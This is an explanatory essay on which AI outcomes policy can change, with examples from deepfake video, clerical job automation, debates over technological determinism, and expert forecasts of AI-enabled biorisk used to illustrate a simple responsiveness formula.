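# Which AI outcomes can policy change, and which will happen regardless?

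## What does it mean to say that policy could change an AI outcome?

Governments and companies can change some effects of artificial intelligence (AI) far more than others. For example, they can limit the spread of fake videos more easily than their creation, because almost anyone can now make a convincing video of a person giving a speech that never happened, but a few companies decide how many people see it.

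*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent AI models to generate 2,420 five-second videos of people speaking in public, then asked about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to tell a sample of them from real footage. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes. They did worst with clips that a model called LTX 2.3 had built from the first frame of a real video. They called 25.2% of those clips fake, compared with 24.0% of the genuine clips, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The clips had no sound, which may have hidden some clues. LTX 2.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. It took about three minutes to generate each clip on a single data-centre chip.

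How many people see such a clip depends partly on platforms' product decisions. A US federal judge found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time, and 7% of their Instagram time, on posts from friends, according to SpaceDaily's *Meta wins major antitrust case as US judge rules no monopoly* (2025). They mostly watch short videos by strangers, and Meta, which owns both platforms, controls the algorithm that picks them. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content without a label and stop recommending accounts that keep posting it. Meta still allows labelled fakes, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that it will enforce the rule well. Two weeks before Meta's announcement, TikTok launched a deepfake-detection tool for public figures worldwide, as CP24's *TikTok launches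 tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reports.

### Outcomes and levers

An *outcome* is an effect of AI on the world, described precisely enough that one could later say whether, when and how severely it happened. For example, "In 2027 an unlabelled fake video of a head of government gets ten million views on Instagram" is an outcome. "AI destroys trust" is too vague to count, because nobody could name the day it came true.

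A *policy lever* is an action that a government, company or other body could take that might alter an outcome. Examples include laws, technical standards, product decisions and refusals to sell. "Policy" here therefore covers company rules, such as Meta's labelling rule, as well as legislation.

A *feasible lever* is one that identifiable actors could adopt and enforce within the period in question, given their powers and interests. Many levers do not meet this test. *AI Policy Levers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies a similar test to the US government. It reviews the tools that the government has under existing law and assesses how plausible the use of each on AI would be. Legal power alone does not make a lever feasible. In December 2024 New York used its power to ban handing the future work of state employees to automated systems, but its leaders did not want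 to keep the ban. The state repealed it two months later, on terms that the governor and legislative leaders had settled in private, and it never took effect. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces this history.

A feasible lever can also work as designed and still achieve less than policymakers hoped. After India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians used Facebook and Instagram significantly more than expected from a statistical comparison country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). This is *substitution*, in which a restricted product, supplier or actor is replaced by another that serves the same purpose. The ban greatly reduced the use of TikTok but presumably had much less effect on how much people watched short videos.

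### Three classes on one scale

A *robust* outcome is one that no feasible lever would change much. One example is the public's ability to make convincing fake video in 2027. Copies of the open-weight models are already on private computers, and no government can recall them. Refusals by commercial suppliers would not help much either. Shykula and colleagues used four commercial models through a platform that blocked fake official statements, so they made those clips with the three open models in their study.

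An outcome is *actor-dependent* if the choices of a few identifiable actors could change it substantially. One example is how often Instagram recommends unlabelled fakes, which depends mainly on Meta.

An outcome is *coordination-dependent* if only many actors acting together could change it. One example is whether the open-weight video models of 2028 will be better than today's. Alibaba, Tencent and Lightricks made the three models in the study. If one of them stopped publishing, the others could continue, and new developers could join them. Only an agreement among most developers, or among their governments, would prevent the models from improving.

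The classes fall along a single scale, which measures how many actors would have to act together to change the outcome substantially. It runs from outcomes that a single company could change to those that no group anyone could assemble would be able to change. The boundaries are imprecise, and the one between coordination-dependent and robust outcomes is largely a judgement about politics. If nobody can get the necessary parties to agree within the period, there is no feasible way to change the outcome, and it counts as robust. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact about video models and still classify them differently, because one has more confidence in treaties.

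The border between few actors and many is also unclear. Meta decides what Instagram recommends, but not what people see across social media. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps. When TikTok went offline for half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram picked up the largest shares of the time. An outage is much harsher than a labelling rule, so these episodes do not show that users would leave a platform over labels. But they do show that the total reach of fake video depends on at least three companies, and that if only one of them acted, large audiences would remain on the others' platforms.

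"Substantially" is also a matter of degree. *Responsiveness*, the change in an outcome's probability or severity that a given lever would bring about, can be tiny, middling or nearly total. It is closely related to an idea philosophers have used, contingency. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) use the term for how much of the value of a state of affairs one can credit to a particular agent's decision, which they judge by comparing the world with how things would have gone otherwise. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* takes a version from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in which contingency is an expected share of time, so an event that only brings forward something bound to happen later scores low but not zero. The three classes differ from contingency in that they concern every lever within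 reach, whoever holds it, rather than one agent's choice.

The technology researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, reaches a similar position from social science. She rejects both the belief that a technology leads to one fixed result and the reply that any future is possible. She argues that new technologies and new laws make some futures easier to reach and others harder. Her model is a doctor, who treats a patient without guaranteeing a result, watches what happens and adjusts. A person can sort outcomes this way without first settling the older dispute over whether technology as a whole follows a fixed course.

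### Whether, when, how severely, and for whom

Policy may change whether an outcome happens, when it happens, how severe it is, or who bears it, and it may change one of these without changing the others. The common prediction that AI will take over clerical work is too vague. A usable version would be that by 2035, software will do most of the tasks that office clerks in the United States did in 2025.

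Policy looks unlikely to change *whether* AI takes over clerical tasks, although the takeover is not certain. Clerical jobs rank high on measures of "exposure", which estimate how far AI can help to complete an occupation's tasks. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these measures do not forecast job losses, and the paper underlying it, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), predicts that only some of the changes will end in lost jobs. But the country's roughly 2.5 million office clerks work for employers of every kind, so a government that wanted to keep their tasks in human hands would have to bind private firms throughout the economy for a decade. Nothing of that scope looks feasible, which puts this aspect at or near the robust end of the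 scale.

Policy can change when an outcome happens. New York's LOADinG Act began with state agencies and now covers nearly every public employer in the state, including school districts, counties, towns and public universities. These employers may not use AI to displace staff or transfer duties that employees currently perform to an AI system. Municipal governments and school districts outside New York City had about 450,000 full-time workers in 2022, though only some of them were clerks. The protections expire on 1 July 2028. Unless the state renews them, they only postpone displacement for one group of clerks, and they do nothing for clerks in private offices. The delay still has value, because a few more years may be enough for an older school secretary to reach retirement.

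Policy could change an AI outcome by changing how severe it is. Software that can do a clerk's tasks can replace the clerk or make the clerk faster, and employers choose between the two. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) describes both paths. In the first, AI substitutes for many kinds of labour and drives wages down. In the second, it helps the least experienced workers most, as it did in a study of 5,000 customer-support staff, and incomes become more equal if employers share the gains. Some payroll evidence fits the first path. Employment has fallen more for young workers in occupations with high AI exposure, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, although this correlation cannot show how much of the fall AI caused. Severity also includes losses to workers who keep their jobs. A 2025 print of the bill that widened New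 York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), counted cuts in regular hours, wages or benefits as "partial displacement".

Policy can change who bears the harm from an AI outcome. Manning and colleagues combined workers' exposure to AI with a measure of how well they could cope with losing a job, based on their savings, age, location and transferable skills. Of the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million have above-median capacity to adapt, including software developers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and low capacity to adapt. They work mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% of them are women. A government could direct savings support or retraining at these 6.1 million without saving any clerical jobs. Measures that reduce the harm from an outcome without preventing it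 are called *adaptation*. The evidence behind these figures comes mostly from local layoffs that left the rest of the job market intact. If AI hits many related occupations at once, a worker's own savings and skills may matter less than whether any suitable jobs are left.

New York's law also changes this fourth aspect. It protects public clerks but not private ones, and if the Manhattan Institute is right that it will slow adoption and make the public sector more expensive, the state's residents will pay for that protection. The institute opposes the law for that reason. CSEA, a union of public employees, supports it, as the title of its *Legislative Victory* (2026) shows. Both treat the law as changing what happens to public workers but disagree about whether the change is good, which is a separate question from whether policy can change the outcome.

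### How the description and the period alter the answer

"Clerks in New York's school districts lose duties to AI before July 2028" is an actor-dependent outcome because the state's legislature and governor could change it, and they have. "Clerks around the world lose most of their duties to AI by 2040" is probably robust, even though it involves the same technology and includes the New York clerks. So a person who calls the automation of office work unstoppable and a union official who has just stopped some of it may both be right.

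Almost any outcome can be made to look controllable by describing it narrowly enough, or uncontrollable by describing it broadly enough. The remedy is to fix the description and the date before asking who could change the outcome.

Policy can have either less or more influence on an outcome over a longer period. Its influence can weaken as laws expire and users and suppliers find substitutes. It can also grow, because governments have time to develop new policies. No government can negotiate a treaty or staff a new regulator by next spring, but several might by 2035. The open-weight models already in circulation will remain there over any period, though policy has more chance to influence the quality of later models the further ahead one looks.

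### Likelihood and changeability

A forecast gives the likelihood of an outcome, and changeability is how much that likelihood would differ if someone decided otherwise. People easily mistake either one for the other.

The spread of unlabelled AI video to large Instagram audiences in 2027 is *likely but changeable*. Harrison Dupré describes Meta's platforms as full of fake veterans and faith healers, and detection is hard. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, and the best averaged 72.7 across the generators, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of real and AI video. Meta could still cut the reach of such video sharply, for instance by recommending realistic footage only from accounts with a known history, though it would lose some content and annoy some honest creators. The high probability depends mostly on a guess about what Meta will choose,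 and a regulator with the power to fine the company could give it reason to choose differently.

The opposite mismatch is an outcome that is *unlikely but not preventable*. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model to fake a mayor's evacuation order, and the clip spreads through private chats until a crowd panics. The chance of this in any given town and year is tiny because few people would want to do it, not because any authority prevents it. No supplier can refuse the request because the model has already been downloaded, private chats don't depend on a recommendation algorithm that could limit the clip's spread, and the police arrive afterwards. Criminal penalties might deter a few of the people tempted to try it. A worried town would do better to set up a phone line where residents can check whether an order is real.

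## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. If determinists are right, many AI outcomes that policy seems able to change will happen regardless. A company that declined to build a product, or a country that declined to use it, would only leave the work and the profit to someone else.

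Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. They conclude that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs.

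The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. An engineer who accepts the argument will expect somebody else to do the work anyway, and so has less reason to turn the job down. The three therefore gain if people believe the argument, though it may still be right.

### The case for a fixed course

Inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert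 K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, held that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries need explaining. According to Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of parallel discoveries into a set of 1,546 and found that the inventors were nearly interchangeable.

Parallel inventions are good evidence that most inventions do not depend on one person, but weaker evidence that they do not depend on a particular kind of society. Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same process for smelting aluminium, both lived in industrial countries with electric generators, patent law and buyers for cheap metal. A list of parallel inventions also leaves out everything that people invented only once, so it cannot show how common the parallels are. Gunpowder, the stirrup and the compass each seem to have had a single origin,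 though even that is ambiguous, because people who can copy a device have no reason to reinvent it.

Isolated societies are a better test, since they could not copy each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that problems often have only one efficient solution.

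In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner gave an older and more careful account of why machines arrive in sequence. He argued that what people know and what they can make limit every age. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood steam, but a steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and they struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder. Many industries also have to change together before a new machine is useful, which requires specialised firms and a large stock of capital. So nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Heilbroner called his evidence suggestive rather than proof, and he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

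Some technologies must come before others, but this constrains the course of technology less than Barnett and colleagues' argument requires. If two technologies both depend on a third, the third must come first, but a society can then develop the other two in either order, or develop only one. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago gives the example that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Drago co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, and wants engineers to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, so he too has an interest in the answer.

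Barnett and colleagues also argue that a society can give up a technology if it has a good substitute, but not if the technology offers a large, quick and irreplaceable advantage, as nuclear weapons do. Many countries could give up nuclear power, for example, because they had coal and gas. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They argue that AI could raise output in almost every kind of work, so any country that declined it would soon fall far behind.

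This claim is narrower than the one about the stream. Drago complains that it is also unfalsifiable, since a determinist can always say that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair when someone judges the advantage only after seeing whether people gave the technology up. A determinist could answer it by rating technologies in advance on how large their advantages are, how quickly they arrive and how easily they can be replaced, and then checking which technologies governments restrained.

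### How competition narrows the choice

The essay asserts that competition defeats attempts to refuse a technology, but explains little about how. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had worked out a mechanism in 2015. Scholars mostly used "technological determinism" to dismiss ideas, and Dafoe wanted to rescue what was useful in the concept. He treated it as a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's tendency to develop autonomously or to shape society. A person can accept one tendency and doubt the other. For instance, someone might think that nobody could have prevented the car, but that cities chose how much of their land to give it.

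The claims also differ in strength. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), citing Dafoe, describes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, and a weaker form, in which society pushes back but technical momentum matters more. Barnett and colleagues are close to the strong form. Heilbroner preferred "soft determinism", a term he took from the philosopher William James.

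Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, mainly because they study history at different scales. A historian of the 1870s sees rival inventors and their lawyers racing to patent the telephone, and that race could have gone differently. Between 1850 and 1950, though, the telephone spread across the industrial world, and at that scale it hardly matters whether Bell or Gray got the patent. Many small differences cancel out over a long period and a large area. The automation of clerical work likewise looks more open to choice in New York's public offices than in the world as a whole.

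His mechanism, which he called *military–economic adaptationism*, explains why large-scale history might follow a narrow path even if nobody wants it to. It works by selection:

1. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war.
3. Societies that choose otherwise lose trade, territory or independence, unless they copy their rivals in time.
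4. After enough rounds, the societies that remain have mostly made the same choices.

The argument does not require technology to have a will of its own, or leaders to like what they adopt. A ruler who hates muskets may buy them because neighbouring states have them. Dafoe saw the argument as a special case of a broader theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which also allows for accounts in which social groups shape technology.

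Competitive selection is the best argument for determinism, and it also shows when determinism should fail. Selection is weak when rivals are few or distant, when the advantage is small or slow to appear, and when competitors can agree to hold back and check that the others do. Countries have tended to adopt new technologies faster when power was spread among many states than when a few dominated, which fits the theory. Competition therefore varies, and governments can sometimes change it. Heilbroner had made a similar point about markets. He thought determinism was a problem of one historical period, when capitalism had released technical change but institutions to control it were still rudimentary.

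### Paths that diverged

Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed, which makes the Aztecs a poor example of convergence. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them with packs. He accepts that carts would have been more efficient. So a society can know of a better method for centuries without adopting it. However, the Spanish conquest then brought wheeled transport to Mexico through the kind of selection that Dafoe describes.

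Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, objects to the way determinists choose their evidence. His *No True Scotland* collects societies that took unusual paths. Cahokia, in North America, was a complex, hierarchical society with no writing system. The cities of the Indus Valley had trade, monuments and a script, but a far more egalitarian social structure than the early states of their time. Dismissing such cases as not true technological civilisations easily becomes circular. If a society must have writing and stone monuments to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations will turn out to have developed them.

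The surviving evidence may also make the past look more uniform than it was. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, higher than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned them down, and historians know much more about societies that built in stone.

A better reason to set old cases aside is that capitalism changed how technology develops. Heilbroner later wrote that an "economic force field" guides technical change in market societies, so its path in nineteenth-century America is easier to explain than its path in ancient China. Maas answers that agrarian societies innovated too, and that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier paths were dead ends. This only partly meets the objection. His cases show that physics and human needs leave several workable paths open, but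 not that many stay open to firms and armies that compete every day, as most AI developers do.

Maas gives evidence that the side with less advanced technology sometimes wins a competition. Raiders known as the Sea Peoples helped to bring down rich Bronze Age states whose technology they lacked, and complex supply chains left some states more exposed to ecological shocks.

Another objection to Mechanize is that chance can change the course of history, but this is a better argument about catastrophes than about the general direction of invention. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. If history contains many moments like this, their effects could multiply until one possible world looks nothing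 like another. But small differences grow only where nothing pushes outcomes back together, and competition often does. Ten countries might get electricity in different decades for accidental reasons, but they would all end up with it. A nuclear war is different because the survivors might not recover.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy takes a position between the two camps. He starts from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether life would evolve the same way if its history were rewound and run again. Clancy thinks technology would differ a good deal on a second run, because inventors combine existing parts and explore the enormous number of possible combinations haphazardly. A design that gets an early lead, often by luck, then attracts more users and more research. But the useful combinations may be few, different routes can lead to the same laws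 of nature, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that policy can probably do much to change the timing, order and details of technologies, while the major paradigms would tend to appear eventually.

Language models fit this division fairly well, because the two sides disagree about when AI would arrive rather than whether it would. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They think the short gap shows that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. Drago points to the choices people made. Google published the design behind these models, the transformer, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its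 staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. Nobody knows how long other developers would have taken, so "decades" is a guess.

### Systems that harden with age

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* to explain how a technology could be open to choice at one time and nearly immovable at another. A young system is easy to shape because few people have built anything around it. As it grows, it gains factories and regulations, as well as trained staff, investors and customers, most of whom lose something if it changes.

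One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The US government began it during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was complete, and politicians argued for years about what to do with the concrete and turbines that remained. In 1933 the dam became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development scheme that nobody had in mind when the work began.

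People give a technological system its direction, and a large enough shock can still change it, even when momentum makes it look inevitable to those who encounter it late. As momentum builds, an AI outcome can become harder for policy to change, even if the technology itself stays the same. A rule on how schools may use AI tutors is easy to introduce before schools have reorganized their timetables, contracts and staffing around the tutors. Ten years later, the same rule might require funding, a transition period and a dispute with suppliers.

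### From invention to effects

Even if determinists are right about invention, and somebody will build software that can do all of an office clerk's work whatever governments do, the effects on clerks are not necessarily fixed. They would be fixed only if, under any policy, employers adopted the software at about the same time and in about the same form, and the gains and losses fell on the same people.

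Inventions are not automatically adopted. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, and nobody built an industry on it. Heilbroner recounts that the system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. This is hard for a simple determinist to explain, because even independent invention in two countries did not lead to adoption in either.

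The same invention can also have different effects. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less useful there than in Europe. Some effects occur without their supposed cause. Engineers used to say that the typewriter brought women into offices, but Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's reply that Japan had women office workers while hardly using typewriters.

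Heilbroner sensibly thought that a society's machines largely determine what kinds of workers and supervisors it needs, but not who owns the machines or who governs. The Soviet Union and the United States ran similar factories under very different political systems. He expected the computer to give society "the technician and the bureaucrat", but would not say whether it would also bring the capitalist or the commissar.

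The military historian Alex Roland, whose work Jedlička uses, compares a new technology to a door that people open and then decide whether to go through. Dafoe's mechanism suggests that the decision to go through is often less than free, since a country may see its rivals adopting the technology. But rivals seldom force every detail of how it is used. An army that must adopt drones to survive can still choose who authorises a strike, unless that choice slows it down enough to lose battles.

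Three of the determinists' premises hold up reasonably well. Prerequisites limit what people can build at any time. Most inventions do not depend on a single inventor, so one person's or one firm's refusal seldom prevents them. A country suffers badly if it declines a technology that gives its rivals a large, quick and irreplaceable advantage. The evidence does not support the claims that feasible technologies must arrive in one order, that each problem has one efficient solution, or that a technology's existence determines its effects.

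Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and they ask engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this inconsistent, since nobody needs to work for something that is bound to happen. It is consistent if a technology is certain to arrive but its timing can change, but then policy can change the timing too.

### Why the record does not settle the dispute

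People who know the same facts about AI can still disagree about whether its course is fixed, because they read the history of technology differently. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) compare "transformationalists", who think AI will transform society, with "skeptics", and argue that the two groups disagree less about engineering than about how technology changes in the long run.

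Their clearest example is a disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks that it follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. A standard S-curve has the formula *x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))*, where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *m* the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly *K·e^(r(t − m))*, an exponential. Data from the early part of the curve are therefore very little help in working out where the ceiling is, or whether there is one, so each man has to rely on his general view of history.

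Determinist views can be tested if they make specific predictions, such as when and in which country a technology will be developed. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the US figure was about 92% and still rising. But the claim that humanity will develop a technology eventually can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time. Barnett and colleagues rely on this when they say that one generation without cloned humans proves little.

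Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini trace this to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the advantage would be so great. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Jedlička draws the same lesson from Merton, who illustrated the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The parallel is imperfect, because belief alone can cause a bank run, while an AI system also has to work. But belief matters a great deal for outcomes that depend on coordination. A government that is sure its rivals will build a system whatever it does has little reason to offer them a deal, and without an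 offer, the rivals have good reason to keep building.

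## How can the effect of a policy on an outcome be estimated?

Someone who suspects that an AI outcome is inevitable can check by comparing how likely it is under current policy with how likely it would be under a different one. For an outcome *O* and a policy lever *L*, responsiveness is

*R(L) = P(O under current policy) − P(O with L)*

where *P* stands for probability. Suppose an unlabelled fake video of a head of government has a 40% chance of reaching ten million people next year, and a stricter platform rule would cut that to 25%. The outcome's responsiveness to the rule is then 15 percentage points. A negative result would mean that the rule makes the outcome more likely.

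An outcome is robust if *R(L)* stays small for every feasible lever. This is hard to establish, because finding that one lever has little effect doesn't show that the others would fail too. A single lever with a large effect, however, is enough to show that policy can change the outcome. The search should also cover combinations of levers, since blocking one route to an outcome may do little if another stays open.

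How much a reduction in probability matters depends on the harm. A cut of 0.85 percentage points would hardly matter for the fake video, but for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the same cut in annual risk would save an average of 850 lives a year. If a policy would make an outcome milder rather than less likely, one can compare expected harm, such as the average number of deaths or lost jobs, instead of probabilities.

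*R(L)* is the effect of a lever that somebody actually uses. To estimate what a mere proposal will achieve, one multiplies it by *q*, the chance that the relevant actors adopt and enforce the lever:

*expected reduction = q × R(L)*

### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for a worked example. This Forecasting Research Institute study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They also gave *conditional forecasts*, estimates of how likely an outcome is if a stated condition holds.

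The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. By these estimates, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk (1.25 − 0.3), and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them (1.25 − 0.4), or about 89%.

The safeguards were stricter than the study's headline findings suggest. Those findings mention only measures against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The full scenario appears further down in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

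- Frontier models, the most capable ones, must be proprietary and have closed weights, so the public cannot download them.
- These models have safeguards against jailbreaking.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen both customers and orders for suspicious requests.

The omission matters because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Closing the weights is also probably the hardest of the three to achieve, since governments would have to stop their own companies from publishing their best models.

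Suppose, for illustration, that the whole package has a 30% chance of being in force in 2028. The expected risk is then 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.25%, or about 1.0%. The expected reduction in the added risk is only about 27%, compared with 89% if the safeguards were certain to be in force.

If the rules on models had a 50% chance of passing, the screening laws had a 60% chance, and the two were independent, *q* would be 0.3. They probably aren't independent, because a government worried enough to pass one would be more likely to pass the other, which would raise *q*. Enforcement also matters, because a law without it might pass easily but achieve little. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends that licensed auditors enforce the safeguards on models and that sellers of synthetic DNA report customers who fail a legitimacy check.

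The calculation also assumes that the package is adopted either in full or not at all. If only some large economies required screening, the risk would presumably be between 0.4% and 1.25%, but a single figure for the whole package doesn't show where in that range.

### Why differences between medians need care

The 0.85-point reduction is a difference between two group medians, and it may not match what a typical expert believed. Consider three invented experts:

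| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Expert C | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The medians fall by 0.85 points, as in the study, but two of the three experts think the safeguards would do almost nothing. The study's experts may have agreed far more than these three. Finding out requires calculating each expert's own reduction and then summarising those reductions. Means avoid the problem, because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences, but a single extreme forecaster can dominate a mean.

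Experts also disagree widely about the level of risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, though theirs also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The gap between 0.3% at baseline and 0.4% with safeguards means very little given that spread.

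The 0.85 points also apply only if AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If that had a 10% chance of happening by 2028, and the safeguards had no effect otherwise, the overall responsiveness would be 0.085 points.

Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that people may not react to an event as they said they would. The median expert in the 2025 study put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Parry and colleagues ran their survey later that year or afterwards, and their median was still 0.3%. They asked different people, some of whom may not have known about the test or thought it important, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But if experts believed this test result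 would raise the risk fivefold, one would expect the later survey to show some sign of it.

The wording of the condition can also mislead. Suppose governments usually pass screening laws only after somebody has attempted an attack. A forecaster who hears that a law has passed should then raise the estimate of the danger, even if the law itself reduces it. That estimate mixes the law's effect with what its passage reveals about the world, and responsiveness concerns only the effect. Lawford-Smith notes in *Understanding Political Feasibility* that decision theorists have met similar problems with conditionals and have used counterfactuals instead, which concern what would happen if one thing were different. A survey can get closer to a counterfactual by asking participants to imagine two worlds with the same threats, only one of which has the law.

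### What other methods can identify

Researchers rely on forecasts mainly because forecasts can cover policies that nobody has tried and events that have never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts have decades of incident records for cyberattacks, but the base rate for sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so experts must reason about attacks that have not occurred.

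Some ways of collecting expert estimates are more careful than others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and make estimates, which the organisers then aggregate. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, which helps to curb overconfidence. But even careful estimates may be inaccurate. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), checking them against reality is still an unsolved problem, and different groups of experts give different estimates.

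A *natural experiment* uses an event that researchers did not arrange and that changed conditions for some people but not for others. The Facebook and Instagram outage of October 2021 is an example, because users lost access for reasons unrelated to their own habits. Researchers could therefore attribute the jump in TikTok and YouTube use to the outage. India's TikTok ban was a deliberate policy, so its effect is harder to isolate. One common method compares two changes:

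*effect = (India after − India before) − (comparison after − comparison before)*

The subtraction removes trends that India shared with the comparison country. It gives the right answer only if Indians would have followed the same trend as people in that country without the policy, which nobody can observe. The outage left people without an app for only a few hours, so it provides little evidence about their habits over several years.

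Comparisons across countries cover more policies and longer periods, but countries choose their policies for reasons that also affect the results. The Powering Past Coal Alliance, for example, is a group of governments that have pledged to phase out coal power. Jewell and Cherp point out in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* that its members mostly have old power stations and get less than a fifth of their electricity from coal. If coal use later falls faster in these countries than elsewhere, the pledge may have caused little of the difference. Treaties are hard to evaluate for the same reason, because states often sign treaties that commit them to what they already meant to do.

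Even when a policy clearly came before a change, several causes may have contributed. France, Japan and Sweden quickly cut their use of coal and oil in the 1970s and 1980s. They had state-owned electricity companies and nuclear power that they could expand, and they had just been through the oil crises. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) notes that the researchers who compiled these cases did not establish which factor mattered most. Such comparisons are often better evidence about *q* than about *R(L)*, because even when a policy's effect is unclear, they show which kinds of country adopt it.

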